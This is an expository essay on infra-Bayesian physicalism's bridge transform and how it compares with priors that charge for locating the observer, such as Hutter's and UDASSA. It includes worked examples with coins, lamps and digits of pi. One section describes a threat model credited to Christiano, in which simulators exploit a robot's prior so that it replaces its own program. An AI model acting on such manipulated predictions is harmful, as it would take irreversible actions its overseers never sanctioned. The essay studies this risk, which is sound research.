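# The bridge transform of infra-Bayesian physicalism, compared with priors that charge for locating the observer

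## What is the problem of locating the observer?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of how an agent could learn about a universe that contains it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published it in November 2021 as an answer to an older problem about prediction. A theory of physics describes the whole universe from no particular place, but an agent observes only what reaches its sensors, so predicting its observations requires some way to connect the two.

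Suppose a robot with a camera has a complete and correct theory of physics and wants to predict the camera's next picture. The theory describes every quantum field everywhere, but it describes the robot's camera in the same way as all other matter, and nothing in the equations identifies that camera as the robot's own. The equations also don't contain pixels. To predict a pixel value, the robot needs to know where in the universe its camera is and how the charges on the sensor chip become numbers in its memory. To act, it also needs to know how its motor commands move matter. A rule that translates between the physical theory and the robot's observations and actions is called a bridge rule. The dispute is over how much an agent's prior should penalize a hypothesis for needing such a rule, and whether the agent could do without one.

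### Agents that stand outside their world

The problem does not arise in most formal theories of learning, because they model the agent as separate from its environment and connected to it only by actions and observations. Such an agent is usually called Cartesian, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) repeats a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is computing him. Nothing in the game can overwrite the player's policy, which is his rule for choosing actions.

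For a Cartesian agent, a hypothesis is a computer program that prints observations. Its description length is the number of bits needed to write it for some fixed general-purpose computer. The simplicity prior gives each program a starting weight of two to the minus its length, so each extra bit halves the weight. Soares (2015) explains in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that any particular long explanation deserves little credence because there are 2^N possible explanations N bits long, and that good predictors have always done well to prefer the simplest explanation that fits.

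Solomonoff induction is the method of prediction that follows from this prior. The agent starts with all programs, deletes those whose output contradicts what it has seen, and predicts using the weights of the rest. In an invented example, suppose the agent has seen 0101 and only two programs remain, a 4-bit program that repeats 01 forever and a 7-bit program that prints 0101 followed by ones. Their weights are 1/16 and 1/128, so the agent expects a 0 next with probability 8/9. If the next bit is a 1, the agent deletes the shorter program even though it is simpler. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge to the true probabilities for any source of bits that a computer could simulate.

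AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, extends the method to programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. It uses the simplicity prior to compute the expected reward of every sequence of actions up to some horizon, then takes the first action of the best sequence.

### What the bridge rule adds

In this framework, the laws of physics alone are not a hypothesis, because they don't output the camera's pixels. The program also has to simulate the physics, find the camera and read off the picture. In an interview with Daniel Filan for episode 14 of his podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that physicists use Occam's razor to arrive at short, elegant equations, but that translating quantum fields into what a camera records is monstrously complex, and a Cartesian agent has to count the complexity of both.

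*Building Phenomenological Bridges*, by Rob Bensinger, uses a toy case to show that the two parts can trade off against each other. An agent called Cai believes it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid whose tiles are white, black or gray, and it sees its four neighbours as patches of cyan, magenta and yellow. One hypothesis has a simple bridge rule (black looks cyan, white looks yellow, gray looks magenta) but needs two physical laws, each with an exception. Another has a single law, under which neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, but its bridge rule has an exception for a gray tile to the north, which looks black. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen so far, but they give different predictions for what it will see next.

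Cai therefore has to judge the physics and the bridge rules together. Bensinger notes that if the prior didn't penalize complex bridge rules, an agent could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complicated experience. With too large a penalty, the agent would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states.

### Two answers

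One answer is to make the rule that finds the observer part of the hypothesis. The agent weights each pair of universe and location by two to the minus L, where L is the combined length in bits of the physics and the rule. If the physics takes 500 bits and the rule takes 300, the pair starts with a weight of two to the minus 800. Priors of this kind, called locating-cost priors, leave Solomonoff induction otherwise unchanged. The agent treats its location as one more unknown and infers it as it would any other, by weighing simplicity against fit with its observations.

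Kosoy and Appel locate the observer by asking which computations the universe runs. Their agent knows its own source code and has hypotheses that describe the universe from a bird's-eye view. As Kosoy explained to Filan, the agent searches the universe for places where its code is running, and it should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there. It can more or less ignore a universe in which the code runs nowhere. Such an agent is a physicalist agent, and the bridge transform is the operation that works out which programs a universe runs.

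Their article is subtitled "a formal theory of naturalized induction." The term "naturalized induction" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, and means learning about a universe when the learner is itself one of the processes in it. According to Soares, a solution must include a way to score the agent's learning, a simplicity prior over possible realities, and a way to pick out the universes that an algorithm could find itself in. The last of these requires a definition of what it means for a universe to "embed" an algorithm, and he reported that intuitions about embedding had been hard to formalize. The bridge transform is an attempt at that definition. Other researchers have stayed closer to AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations, and they class infra-Bayesian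 physicalism among the more extreme departures.

### Why an agent inside the universe cannot model all of it

Moving the agent inside the universe makes it harder to satisfy realizability, the condition that the true environment is among the hypotheses and has a weight above zero. The convergence theorem holds only under this condition. Solomonoff induction meets it by considering every program, which no computer can do.

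Soares analyzes a version that a computer could run, in which the agent considers only programs below some length that take at most t steps between one observation and the next. The agent must simulate these programs to compare them, so it takes more than t steps itself. The universe includes the agent, so simulating the universe also takes more than t steps. The agent therefore excludes the universe it lives in and gives it probability zero. Raising t does not help, because the agent's running time rises with it.

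Demski and Garrabrant make the same point less formally in *Embedded Agency* (2019), using two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and cannot store even one accurate hypothesis about it.

A prior that leaves out the truth sometimes does little harm. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to Kosoy's approach, gives an example with coins. The agent assumes a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely, and so estimates the chance of heads as (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the estimate settles at one half, which is as good as any biased-coin model can do. But suppose each run is twice as long as the last, starting with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails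 and sixteen heads. After these 31 flips the agent has seen 21 heads and puts the chance of another at 22/33, or two thirds. The next 32 flips are all tails. By the end of them the agent leans towards tails by almost the same margin, but the next 64 flips are all heads. The estimate keeps swinging like this however much data the agent sees.

Kosoy gave Filan an example to explain the remedy. An agent receives one bit a day. The even-numbered bits follow a law that the agent has on its list, and the odd-numbered bits follow something it has not thought of. A Bayesian hypothesis must assign probabilities to every bit, and a bad fit on the odd bits can keep the agent from ever settling on the right law for the even bits. The agent needs a hypothesis that gives a law for the even bits and leaves the odd bits unspecified. This hypothesis can be the set of all probability distributions that obey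 the even-bit law, whatever they assign to the odd bits. The true distribution can then be in the set even though the agent could never write it out. Kosoy and Appel build on sets for this reason, and the resulting theory of learning and decision is called infra-Bayesianism.

A reader commenting under *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questions whether an agent has to simulate a thing in order to learn it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns the size of either the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the largest group with no connections at all. Both are very hard to compute in general. But a learner who can choose the network can submit one in which all n points are connected to each other. The function will return n if it measures connected groups and 1 if it measures unconnected ones. Someone replies on the same page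 that the example works but such cases are contrived, and that no class of hypotheses that people could specify and a machine could feasibly learn is likely to contain an exact description of the real universe. This seems right for the robot, because the true universe is missing from its list of hypotheses and even a clever experiment can only help it choose among those on the list.

Another possible remedy, besides sets, is a special kind of oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do. When researchers at MIRI gave AIXI and its environments access to the same kind of oracle, AIXI fell within its own class of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is excellent and perhaps underrated, but they see its assumption of unlimited computation as a serious limitation. The case for sets is strongest for agents with limited computing power, which includes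 every robot anyone could build.

### Beliefs as sets, judged by the worst case

Kosoy and Appel score outcomes by loss, a number the agent wants to keep small. The examples here use a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

Suppose a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, and the agent has no view about where. This is Knightian uncertainty, which means the agent has a set of probability assignments with no weights among them. If it instead thought every value in the range equally likely, it could average them to get a definite chance of 0.55. Without weights it cannot average, so it judges each option by its highest expected loss across the set and picks the option for which that loss is lowest.

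Let winning one dollar have a loss of 0, losing one dollar a loss of 1, and no change a loss of 0.5. Expected loss is linear in the chance of heads, so checking the two ends of the range is enough.

| Option | Loss on heads | Loss on tails | Expected loss at 0.4 | Expected loss at 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to bet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads, win $1 or lose $1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
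| Tails, win $1 or lose $1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Heads, win $1 or lose 50 cents | 0 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.45 |

The agent turns down both even bets and accepts the one at two to one. A Bayesian who assigns heads a chance of 0.55 would take the even bet on heads, with an expected loss of 0.45. The cautious agent gives up that bet in exchange for a guarantee that its expected loss is no higher than the figure in the last column, whatever the coin's true chance of heads within the range.

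This pessimism need not paralyze the agent, even though some catastrophe is always possible, because it applies only within each hypothesis. The agent gives the hypotheses themselves ordinary weights, which a simplicity prior can supply. If it gives weight one half to the coin above and one half to a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads, its worst-case chance of losing an even bet on heads is half of 0.6 plus half of 0.1, or 0.35, so it bets.

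The worst-case rule matters most when something in the environment can predict the agent. In another example from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, and the agent thinks yes and no are equally likely for each. Omega chooses which question to ask. The agent may bet on yes, bet on no or decline, and a bet wins $1.10 or loses $1. A Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no influence on the answer expects to profit and accepts. But Omega foresees both the answers and the bets, and if the Bayesian would get either question wrong, Omega asks him that one. If the answers are independent, he is right about both only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about how Omega chooses has this possibility in its set, finds a negative worst case for every way of betting,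 and declines. The Bayesian could also avoid the loss by assuming that his bets affect the answers, but that would be a strange theory of cause and effect.

The later mathematics uses contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than one. For example, a contribution could put 0.4 on heads and 0.3 on tails. Wyeth and Hutter make a similar allowance for AIXI, because an interaction may stop early and leave some probability unused. Kosoy and Appel need contributions because their calculations remove possibilities, such as those in which the agent acts against the policy it is evaluating, without scaling the remaining weights back up to a total of one.

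An ultracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that also contains everything smaller than its members. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary, and "convex" that it includes every weighted average of its members. For the coin, write a for the weight on heads and b for the weight on tails. The ultracontribution consists of all pairs, neither number negative, with a at most 0.7, b at most 0.6 and a + b at most 1. If Θ is an ultracontribution and L a loss function, the worst-case rule reads

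Θ(L) = the maximum, over all θ in Θ, of Σ θ(x) L(x),

where the sum runs over the outcomes x. Since losses on this scale are never negative, the smaller members cannot raise the maximum, and every figure in the table stands.

When the agent strikes out tails, the remaining pairs have b equal to 0 and a anywhere up to 0.7, so an option with a loss of 1 on heads has a worst case of 0.7. Scaling the weights back up to one would have raised that worst case to 1 and lost the information that the chance of heads was never above 0.7. The missing weight counts as zero loss, the best value on the scale, so a possibility the agent has struck out can never determine its worst case.

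## What do locating-cost priors charge, and what is said to be wrong with the charge?

If K stands for the length in bits of the shortest program, a locating-cost prior gives each pair of universe and location the weight

2^−(K(universe) + K(location)).

Suppose the robot's universe takes 400 bits to describe and the rule for reading its camera takes another 300 (invented numbers, like all those for the robot below). The pair's weight is 2^−700. Kosoy and Appel object to including the 300 bits for the camera rule. The argument for counting them is that otherwise the best-scoring theory would predict nothing.

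### Theories that contain everything

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, makes this case by comparing theories that describe larger and larger worlds. One is a program that prints the counting numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). It is far shorter than any theory in physics. If the whole history of our universe can be coded as a finite string of bits, that string occurs somewhere in the output, so in a sense the program describes our universe perfectly. But it is useless for prediction because the output also contains every other history.

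To use the program, an agent would have to know where in the output to look. Suppose the robot has recorded a million bits. The number n is the nth entry in the list, so the address of a million-bit entry is itself about a million bits long, and using it saves no space over storing the data. The address also doesn't help predict the next bit, because the record followed by a 0 and the record followed by a 1 both occur, at addresses of the same length. A locating-cost prior includes the address in the hypothesis's description length, which is therefore about a million bits and grows with every new observation, while the physics with the camera rule stays at 700 bits.

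Another of Hutter's theories is a program that runs all programs, and so generates every universe a computer could simulate. To find our universe in its output, an agent has to specify the program that generates our universe, which takes the same 400 bits as before. So this theory is only a constant number of bits worse than whatever theory physicists settle on, and the agent gains nothing by adopting it.

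Hutter's criterion applies to pairs of programs, q and s, where q generates a universe and s extracts a stream of observations from it. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s). His observer predicts but does not act, so s is a bridge rule for observations only. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) adopts the criterion to remedy what it calls a fatal flaw of multiverse theories, their lack of predictive power.

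The same sum applies to more familiar theories. Putting the Sun at the center makes the planets' motions simpler, but s must then include a conversion from the Sun's coordinates to what an astronomer on Earth sees. If both models fit the data equally well, the Sun-centered one is better only if it saves more bits in q than the conversion adds to s.

Hutter also gives a reason for halving the weight with each extra bit. If all programs up to some great length are equally likely, and the computer ignores anything written after the end of a program, then shorter programs get more weight because more strings begin with them. Among strings of exactly 10 bits, for example, 64 begin with a given 4-bit program and only 8 begin with a given 7-bit program, so a string picked at random is eight times as likely to run the shorter one.

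The size of the charge depends on what the rule has to contain. Hutter estimates that roughly 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun takes 75 bits. Picking the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person from seven billion takes 33. The total of 111 bits is tiny compared with his rough guess of 20,000 bytes for a program that simulates known physics, or perhaps a tenth of that for the shortest version. Doubling the number of stars adds only one bit, so the charge barely penalizes large universes.

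But the 111 bits only specify a position in a sorted list. A program would still have to recognize stars, planets and people in the output of the physics, and then read off what one of those people sees. Hutter's s includes this work, but his estimate leaves it out. Kosoy and Appel mean the whole translation when they suggest that the bridge rule is probably longer than the laws of physics.

### The same charge in UDASSA

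A similar prior came out of a discussion of which observer, at which moment, a person should expect to be. Hal Finney's *UD + ASSA* (2005) combines the universal distribution with the absolute self-selection assumption. The universal distribution gives every pattern of information a "measure", the chance that a universal computer running a random program prints that pattern. *Summary of UDASSA*, another version of his text, puts this at roughly 2^(−L), where L is the length of the shortest program that prints the pattern. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, a person should treat the present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments. Finney proposes that a person is more likely to be a pattern with high measure.

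Finney's locating cost depends on a conjecture about the shortest programs. A program could print a moment of experience by storing all of it as data, but that would take many bits. Finney strongly suspects that most of the measure comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe in which observers evolve and one that selects the observer. Each part can be short compared with the stored data. Hutter builds this split into his definition, but Finney doesn't. The shortest programs might not have it, since a program could be shorter if it used some of the same bits for both jobs.

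According to *UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, Wei Dai first proposed the theory on the everything-list mailing list and later gave it up for updateless decision theory, which ranks whole policies and does not ask which observer one is. Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. The *UDASSA* topic page on the discussion forum LessWrong also lists Joe Carlsmith's November 2021 examination of the idea.

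Its proponents saw problems early. Finney admitted in his first post that his principle seems to suggest that a person might be a table or the number 3, and he proposed considering only patterns about as complex as ourselves. Five days later, in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) discussed a challenge from Dai about devices that could tell whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can do this, so the universal distribution gives such devices probability zero, and anyone who isn't certain that they are impossible has a reason not to adopt it. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) worried that people would program the theory into an AI, which could then never accept that something uncomputable exists, whatever it observed. He still thought the theory could help lead to a more general account of rationality.

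These objections concern the restriction to computable worlds, and they would still apply if the prior had no penalty for locating the observer. Kosoy and Appel object to the bridge rule itself. They describe four problems with Cartesian agents that need such a rule, and they expect a physicalist agent to avoid these problems or at least suffer less from them.

### Slow learning

If the bridge rule is longer than the laws of physics, the true hypothesis is not simple, and an agent with a simplicity prior may need a lot of data to find it. Kosoy and Appel point out that such an agent initially finds it about as plausible that it is a random clump of dust in outer space as that it is a robot, because a rule for reading observations off the dust is about as long as a rule for reading them off the robot's camera. In their view, the agent therefore has to use some of its evidence to rule out the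 dust. Hutter regards sampling from all locations, living or dead, as an advantage, because he then never has to define what counts as an observer.

The standard reply is that this evidence is easy to get. Suppose the agent predicts each bit by choosing the value with more total weight behind it. Whenever it is wrong, it deletes hypotheses that held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after m mistakes at most 2^−m remains. The true hypothesis keeps its weight of 2^−700, so m cannot exceed 700. The camera rule contributes at most 300 mistakes to that limit. A black-and-white picture from a million-pixel camera contains a million bits, so the robot's lifetime limit of 700 mistakes is less than 0.1% of the number of bits in one picture.

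Kosoy and Appel anticipate this reply. They answer that the bound is about prediction with unlimited computing power, and that an agent with more hypotheses to test needs much more computation. Acting can also be much harder than predicting. They describe a game in which the agent must enter an n-digit password, gets a reward if it is right, and otherwise may try again. With 20 binary digits there are 1,048,576 possible passwords, so the agent needs about half a million tries on average. An agent that predicts "no reward" every time is wrong only once, on the try that succeeds, but its predictions don't help it find the password.

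Kosoy and Appel also cite a result by Russo and Van Roy about Thompson sampling, a method in which the agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. The result gives an upper bound on the agent's regret, the reward it loses by not knowing the truth from the start. The bound rises with the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which measures its uncertainty in bits. According to Kosoy and Appel, the time needed to reach a given level of regret grows with the square of the entropy, so going from 400 bits to 700 would make learning take about three times as long.

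A threefold delay is modest, and the password game is so hard because each failed try rules out only one password and gives no hint about the others. The robot learns something about its surroundings from every camera picture, and it can move a wheel and watch what changes. So the game proves that a long description can take a very long time to learn, but it doesn't follow that a bridge rule does. The complaint is more convincing for agents with little computing power, for which even the search through candidate rules may take too long.

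### A towel over the camera

Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera and all the pixels go black. One hypothesis is that physics works as usual until all the pixels are black, and then the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes. Kosoy told Filan that this sounds crazy as science but quite reasonable to a Cartesian agent. The condition "all pixels are black" is very short when the hypothesis is written in terms of pixels. If the exception adds 12 bits, the hypothesis starts with 1/4,096 of the weight of ordinary physics. A description that gives the camera no special place would first have to specify the camera, which takes about 300 bits, before it could state the exception.

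Hutter's separation of q from s blocks the literal version of this hypothesis, because q takes no input from s and so the laws of physics cannot depend on what the camera shows. But s can contain exceptions too. After an all-black picture, s might invert every later picture or start reading a different camera. These exceptions are also short, and they change what the robot expects to see without changing the physics.

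Any one such hypothesis has little weight, and the robot can delete it as soon as someone removes the towel and nothing strange has happened. The problem is that each simple pattern the camera has not yet shown can come with many different exceptions. The robot has to rule these out pattern by pattern, while a person who understands cameras rules them all out together.

### Where the agent came from

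People count the theory of evolution's explanation of how they came to exist in its favor. They also draw practical conclusions from the theory, for example that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. Kosoy and Appel argue that a Cartesian agent cannot favor a theory for explaining how the agent came to exist, because it takes its own existence for granted. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy went further and said that whatever happened before the agent existed is not defined for it.

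That criticism is fair to AIXI, whose hypotheses only have to return observations and rewards, but less fair to the two-part priors. In Finney's version, the first program creates a universe in which observers evolve, so the hypothesis includes the agent's origins, and the agent can use them to make predictions about bacteria.

The prior still does not directly favor a universe for making the agent likely. For example, two universes might each take 400 bits to describe. In one, a long history leads to factories that build robots of this kind, and in the other, a single robot came together by chance. If a 300-bit rule finds the camera in both, the two hypotheses start with equal weight. A universe that reliably produces such robots can gain an advantage only because more rules, or shorter ones, will find a suitable camera there. How much weight duplicated observers should add is disputed.

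### Simulators who manipulate predictions

The remaining complaint rests on a problem that Kosoy credits to Christiano. The robot's hypotheses include universes with fairly simple physics in which intelligent beings evolve. Suppose the beings in one of them work out that a universe like ours could contain a powerful robot with a locating-cost prior, and they want to influence what it does. They simulate the robot's surroundings and write the resulting camera data into something easy to describe in their own basic physics, such as the spins of electrons. The robot then has two explanations for the same camera data.

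| Hypothesis | Universe | Location | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our universe, read through the robot's camera | 400 bits | 300 bits | 700 bits |
| The simulators' universe, read through their output channel | 410 bits | 50 bits | 460 bits |

The rival hypothesis needs 10 more bits to describe the universe but 250 fewer to specify the location, so its prior probability is 2^240 times higher, or about 2 × 10^72. The robot is therefore practically certain that it is in the simulation. More data won't change this, because both hypotheses have predicted every picture correctly. The robot would reach the same conclusion even if the simulators didn't exist, because the program that describes them is on its list either way.

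The simulators keep their predictions accurate until a moment of their choosing. They then make the simulation predict something wonderful if the robot replaces itself with a different program and something horrible if it doesn't. The robot replaces itself. The wonderful event doesn't happen, which refutes the simulation hypothesis, but by then the new program is already running. Kosoy told Filan that restricting the robot to forecasts would not solve the problem, because the simulators could choose a false forecast that leads to something irreversible in our universe. The bound on mistakes doesn't prevent this, because it allows the robot 700 mistakes and one is enough for the simulators to succeed.

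An ideal agent would run the simulators' program and see what it predicts. A robot with limited computing power would have to infer in some detail what the simulators want. Kosoy and Appel think this is possible if the robot understands such universes well enough.

The size of the threat depends on lengths that nobody knows. With the other numbers fixed, the rival outweighs the camera rule whenever that rule is longer than 60 bits, so it would outweigh even Hutter's bare address of 111 bits, by a factor of 2^51. But the outcome is just as sensitive to the lengths of the two universes. If known physics takes 16,000 bits, the low end of Hutter's guess, then a simulators' universe 2 percent longer than ours would add 320 bits, more than the 250 bits by which its location rule is shorter. All these lengths also depend on the choice of universal computer, which is itself disputed. The simulators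 have one general advantage, because the prior includes every universe a computer could generate and only one of them has to be short enough.

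## How does the bridge transform work out which computations a universe runs?

An agent with limited computing power is unsure about mathematics as well as physics. It can have a program's full text and still not know what the program would print, because finding out takes time. Kosoy told Filan that physicalism started from a setting she calls Turing reinforcement learning, in which an infra-Bayesian agent also has a computer to experiment with. Such an agent has beliefs about how program outputs relate to physical states. For example, it may believe that a calculator's display depends on the answer to a sum. The bridge transform uses these beliefs to work out which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if, as far as the agent can tell, a different output would have required a different physical state.

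### Program outputs and physical states

Kosoy and Appel start with a finite list of programs and a finite set of possible output symbols. A computational universe, written y, assigns an output to every program on the list, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. For example, three programs that each print 0 or 1 give a Γ with eight members. Only one member of Γ has every output right, and the others are mathematically impossible, but an agent that has not run the programs can't tell which member is the true one.

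A physical state, written x, belongs to the physical state space Φ. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one hypothesis can describe the world using particles and another using fields. A physicalist hypothesis Θ is an ultracontribution on Γ × Φ, so each of its members distributes weight over pairs (y, x). If Θ gives no weight to pairs in which a program prints 1 and a certain lamp is off, the agent believes the lamp is on whenever the program prints 1.

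Θ does not list the programs the universe runs, so the bridge transform adds a set α of the computational universes compatible with what physics fixes. Suppose two programs each print 0 or 1, so that Γ is {00, 01, 10, 11}. If α is {00, 01}, the first program prints 0 in every member and the second program's output varies, so the universe runs only the first. If α is {00}, the universe runs both, and if α is all of Γ, it runs neither. If α is {01, 10}, physics fixes that the two outputs differ but does not fix either one. Kosoy and Appel call this entanglement between computations. Because of such cases, they regard a list of realized programs as an imprecise substitute for α.

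Physics cannot fix an output that is mathematically wrong, so the true computational universe must always be in α. Kosoy and Appel write el Γ for the set of pairs (y, α) with y in α. For one program that prints 0 or 1, el Γ has four members:

- (0, {0}) and (1, {1}), where the universe runs the program
- (0, {0, 1}) and (1, {0, 1}), where it does not

### The definition

The bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is an ultracontribution on triples (y, α, x). To belong to Br(Θ), a contribution θ must meet the two conditions in Definition 1.1 of Kosoy and Appel's article.

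1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y is in α.
2. For every map s from Γ to Γ, the following steps turn θ into a member of Θ. Change y to s(y) in every triple, and leave α and x as they are. Delete the weight on any triple whose new y falls outside its α. Then forget α, adding together the weights of triples that have the same y and x.

In symbols, the second condition is

pr_{Γ×Φ} χ_{el Γ×Φ} (s × id)_* θ ∈ Θ for every s : Γ → Γ.

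The steps run from right to left. The map (s × id)_* changes y, χ deletes, and pr forgets α. The weight that ends up on a pair (y′, x) is

θ_s(y′, x) = Σ θ(y, α, x), summed over all y and α with s(y) = y′ and y′ ∈ α.

The second condition is there because physics does not determine which member of α is the true one. So if the agent replaces the actual outputs with those of any other member of α and keeps the physical state the same, it should still believe the result is possible. The deletion step is there because some maps change y to a universe outside α, and α does not imply that such a change is harmless.

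The map that leaves every y unchanged deletes nothing, so forgetting α must turn θ into a member of Θ. The transform therefore adds no new possibilities for outputs and physical states. To see that it also removes none, we can attach the smallest possible set, α = {y}, to each pair in any member of Θ. A map that changes y then moves it outside α, which causes a deletion. What remains is never larger than the original contribution, so it is still in Θ, which contains everything smaller than its members. Forgetting α in Br(Θ) therefore gives back exactly Θ, which is Proposition 2.1.

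Because α = {y} always passes, the agent can never rule out that the universe runs every program on the list.

### Three lamps

Suppose the only program prints the trillionth binary digit of pi, and Φ contains two states of a lamp, on and off. There are four maps s. One changes nothing, one swaps 0 and 1, one sends both outputs to 0, and one sends both to 1.

In case A, the lamp is on if the program prints 1 and off if it prints 0, and the agent has no idea which digit is correct. Θ contains every contribution on the pairs (0, off) and (1, on). The triple (0, {0, 1}, off) represents the possibility that the program prints 0 and the lamp is off, but the universe doesn't run the program. Suppose all the weight is on this triple. The map that sends both outputs to 1 turns it into (1, {0, 1}, off), which survives because 1 is in {0, 1}. Forgetting α then leaves all the weight on (1, off), where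 no member of Θ has any weight, so the test fails. It would fail with even a tiny amount of weight on the triple. With α = {0}, the same map gives (1, {0}, off), which is deleted because 1 is not in {0}. This leaves a contribution with no weight anywhere, which every ultracontribution contains. So the universe certainly runs the program.

In case B, someone has unplugged the lamp, so it is off whatever the program outputs. Θ now contains every contribution on (0, off) and (1, off). The triple (0, {0, 1}, off) passes, because changing the output to 1 gives (1, off), which Θ allows. The triple (0, {0}, off) also passes, as before, so the universe may or may not run the program.

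In case C, the lamp is off and the agent is already certain that the digit is 0. Θ contains only contributions on (0, off). Changing the output to 1 gives (1, off), which Θ excludes, so only α = {0} passes and the program counts as running.

| Case | Pairs that Θ allows | Change (0, {0, 1}, off) so that the output is 1 | Does the universe run the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lamp shows the output | (0, off), (1, on) | Gives (1, off), which Θ excludes | Yes |
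| B: lamp always off, output unknown | (0, off), (1, off) | Gives (1, off), which Θ allows | Perhaps |
| C: lamp off, output known to be 0 | (0, off) | Gives (1, off), which Θ excludes | Yes |

Most people would expect the verdict in case A, but the verdict in case C is strange. The lamp can be the same unplugged lamp as in case B, and the only difference is that the agent has learned a digit of pi. The test compares what the agent believes about the lamp under different outputs. If the agent regards only one output as possible, there is nothing to compare, and the definition treats that output as fixed by physics.

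Proposition 2.7 gives the general rule behind these results. If the transform gives weight to a triple (y, α, x), then Θ must allow x together with every member of α. The proof uses, for any y′ in α, the map that sends everything to y′. This map moves the triple's weight to (y′, x), so some member of Θ must have weight there.

The rule also covers a lamp that is on exactly when two programs both print 1. If the lamp is on, the only compatible computational universe is 11, so the universe runs both programs. If the lamp is off, α can be as large as {00, 01, 10}. Physics then rules out both programs printing 1, but it needn't fix either output. Whether the universe has to run these programs therefore depends on what they would print.

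### Why ordinary probability is not enough

Case C is an extreme example of a problem with all ordinary probability distributions. Suppose the agent had a single distribution P over program outputs and physical states. The matching ultracontribution contains P and everything smaller. If θ is a member of its bridge transform with total weight one, forgetting α must turn θ into P, since P is the only member of the ultracontribution with total weight one.

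Suppose θ gives some weight to a triple (y, α, x) where α also contains a different universe y′. The map that changes y to y′ and leaves everything else alone adds the triple's weight to the pair (y′, x), which already had weight exactly P(y′, x). The pair now has more weight than P allows, so θ fails the test. Every α must therefore contain only y, which means that the universe runs every program on the list. The unplugged lamp doesn't affect this argument.

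Contributions with a total below one can put a little more weight on "the universe does not run the program". For the unplugged lamp, the greatest weight the transform can put on this is the smaller of the highest probability the agent allows for output 0 and the highest it allows for output 1. The maps that send everything to 0 and everything to 1 impose these two limits. If the agent gives each output a probability of exactly one half, the greatest weight is 0.5, but a contribution that reaches it has a total of only 0.5. If the agent is 99 percent sure that the output is 0, the greatest weight is 0.01.

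Knightian uncertainty raises this limit. If the agent allows any probability of a 1 from 0.4 to 0.7, the probability of a 0 can be as high as 0.6, and the limit is 0.6. If it allows any probability from 0 to 1, as in case B, the limit is 1. The transform can distinguish a lamp that shows an output from one that ignores it only to the extent that the agent considers both outputs possible and doesn't assign them precise probabilities. The bridge transform would therefore need sets of distributions even for an agent that could model its whole universe.

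### A noisy lamp

Most physical processes depend only partly on a computation. Suppose the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the digit of pi, and believes the lamp is off with probability 0.8 if the digit is 0 and 0.3 if it is 1.

| Lamp | Chance if the output is 0 | Chance if the output is 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| On | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

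The last column is the overlap of the two distributions. One minus the overlap is their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Here that distance is also 0.5. According to Proposition 2.6, the greatest probability that the universe does not run the program is one minus that distance, so it is 0.5 for this lamp.

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism: Proofs Part I*, the appendix to Kosoy and Appel's article, constructs a contribution that reaches this limit. For the noisy lamp, the contribution has weight 0.3 on (0, {0, 1}, off), 0.2 on (0, {0, 1}, on) and 0.5 on (0, {0}, off). If the map leaves 0 unchanged, dropping α gives the lamp's exact chances under output 0. If the map changes 0 to 1, the third weight disappears and the first two move to (1, off) and (1, on). Neither exceeds the lamp's chance of that state under output 1, which is 0.3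 for off and 0.7 for on, so the contribution passes.

No contribution can put a weight of more than 0.5 on triples with α = {0, 1}. The appendix restates the second condition in terms of payoffs. If each pair of output and lamp state is given any payoff between 0 and 1, then after any map s and the deletions, the expected payoff under θ must not exceed the highest expected payoff under Θ. Suppose the payoff is 1 on (1, off) and 0 elsewhere, and s sends everything to 1. Then all the weight on triples with α = {0, 1} and the lamp off earns a payoff of 1. The highest expected payoff under Θ is 0.3, so this weight is at most 0.3. Similarly, the map that sends everything to 0 gives a limit of 0.2 for the weight with the lamp on, and the two limits add up to 0.5.

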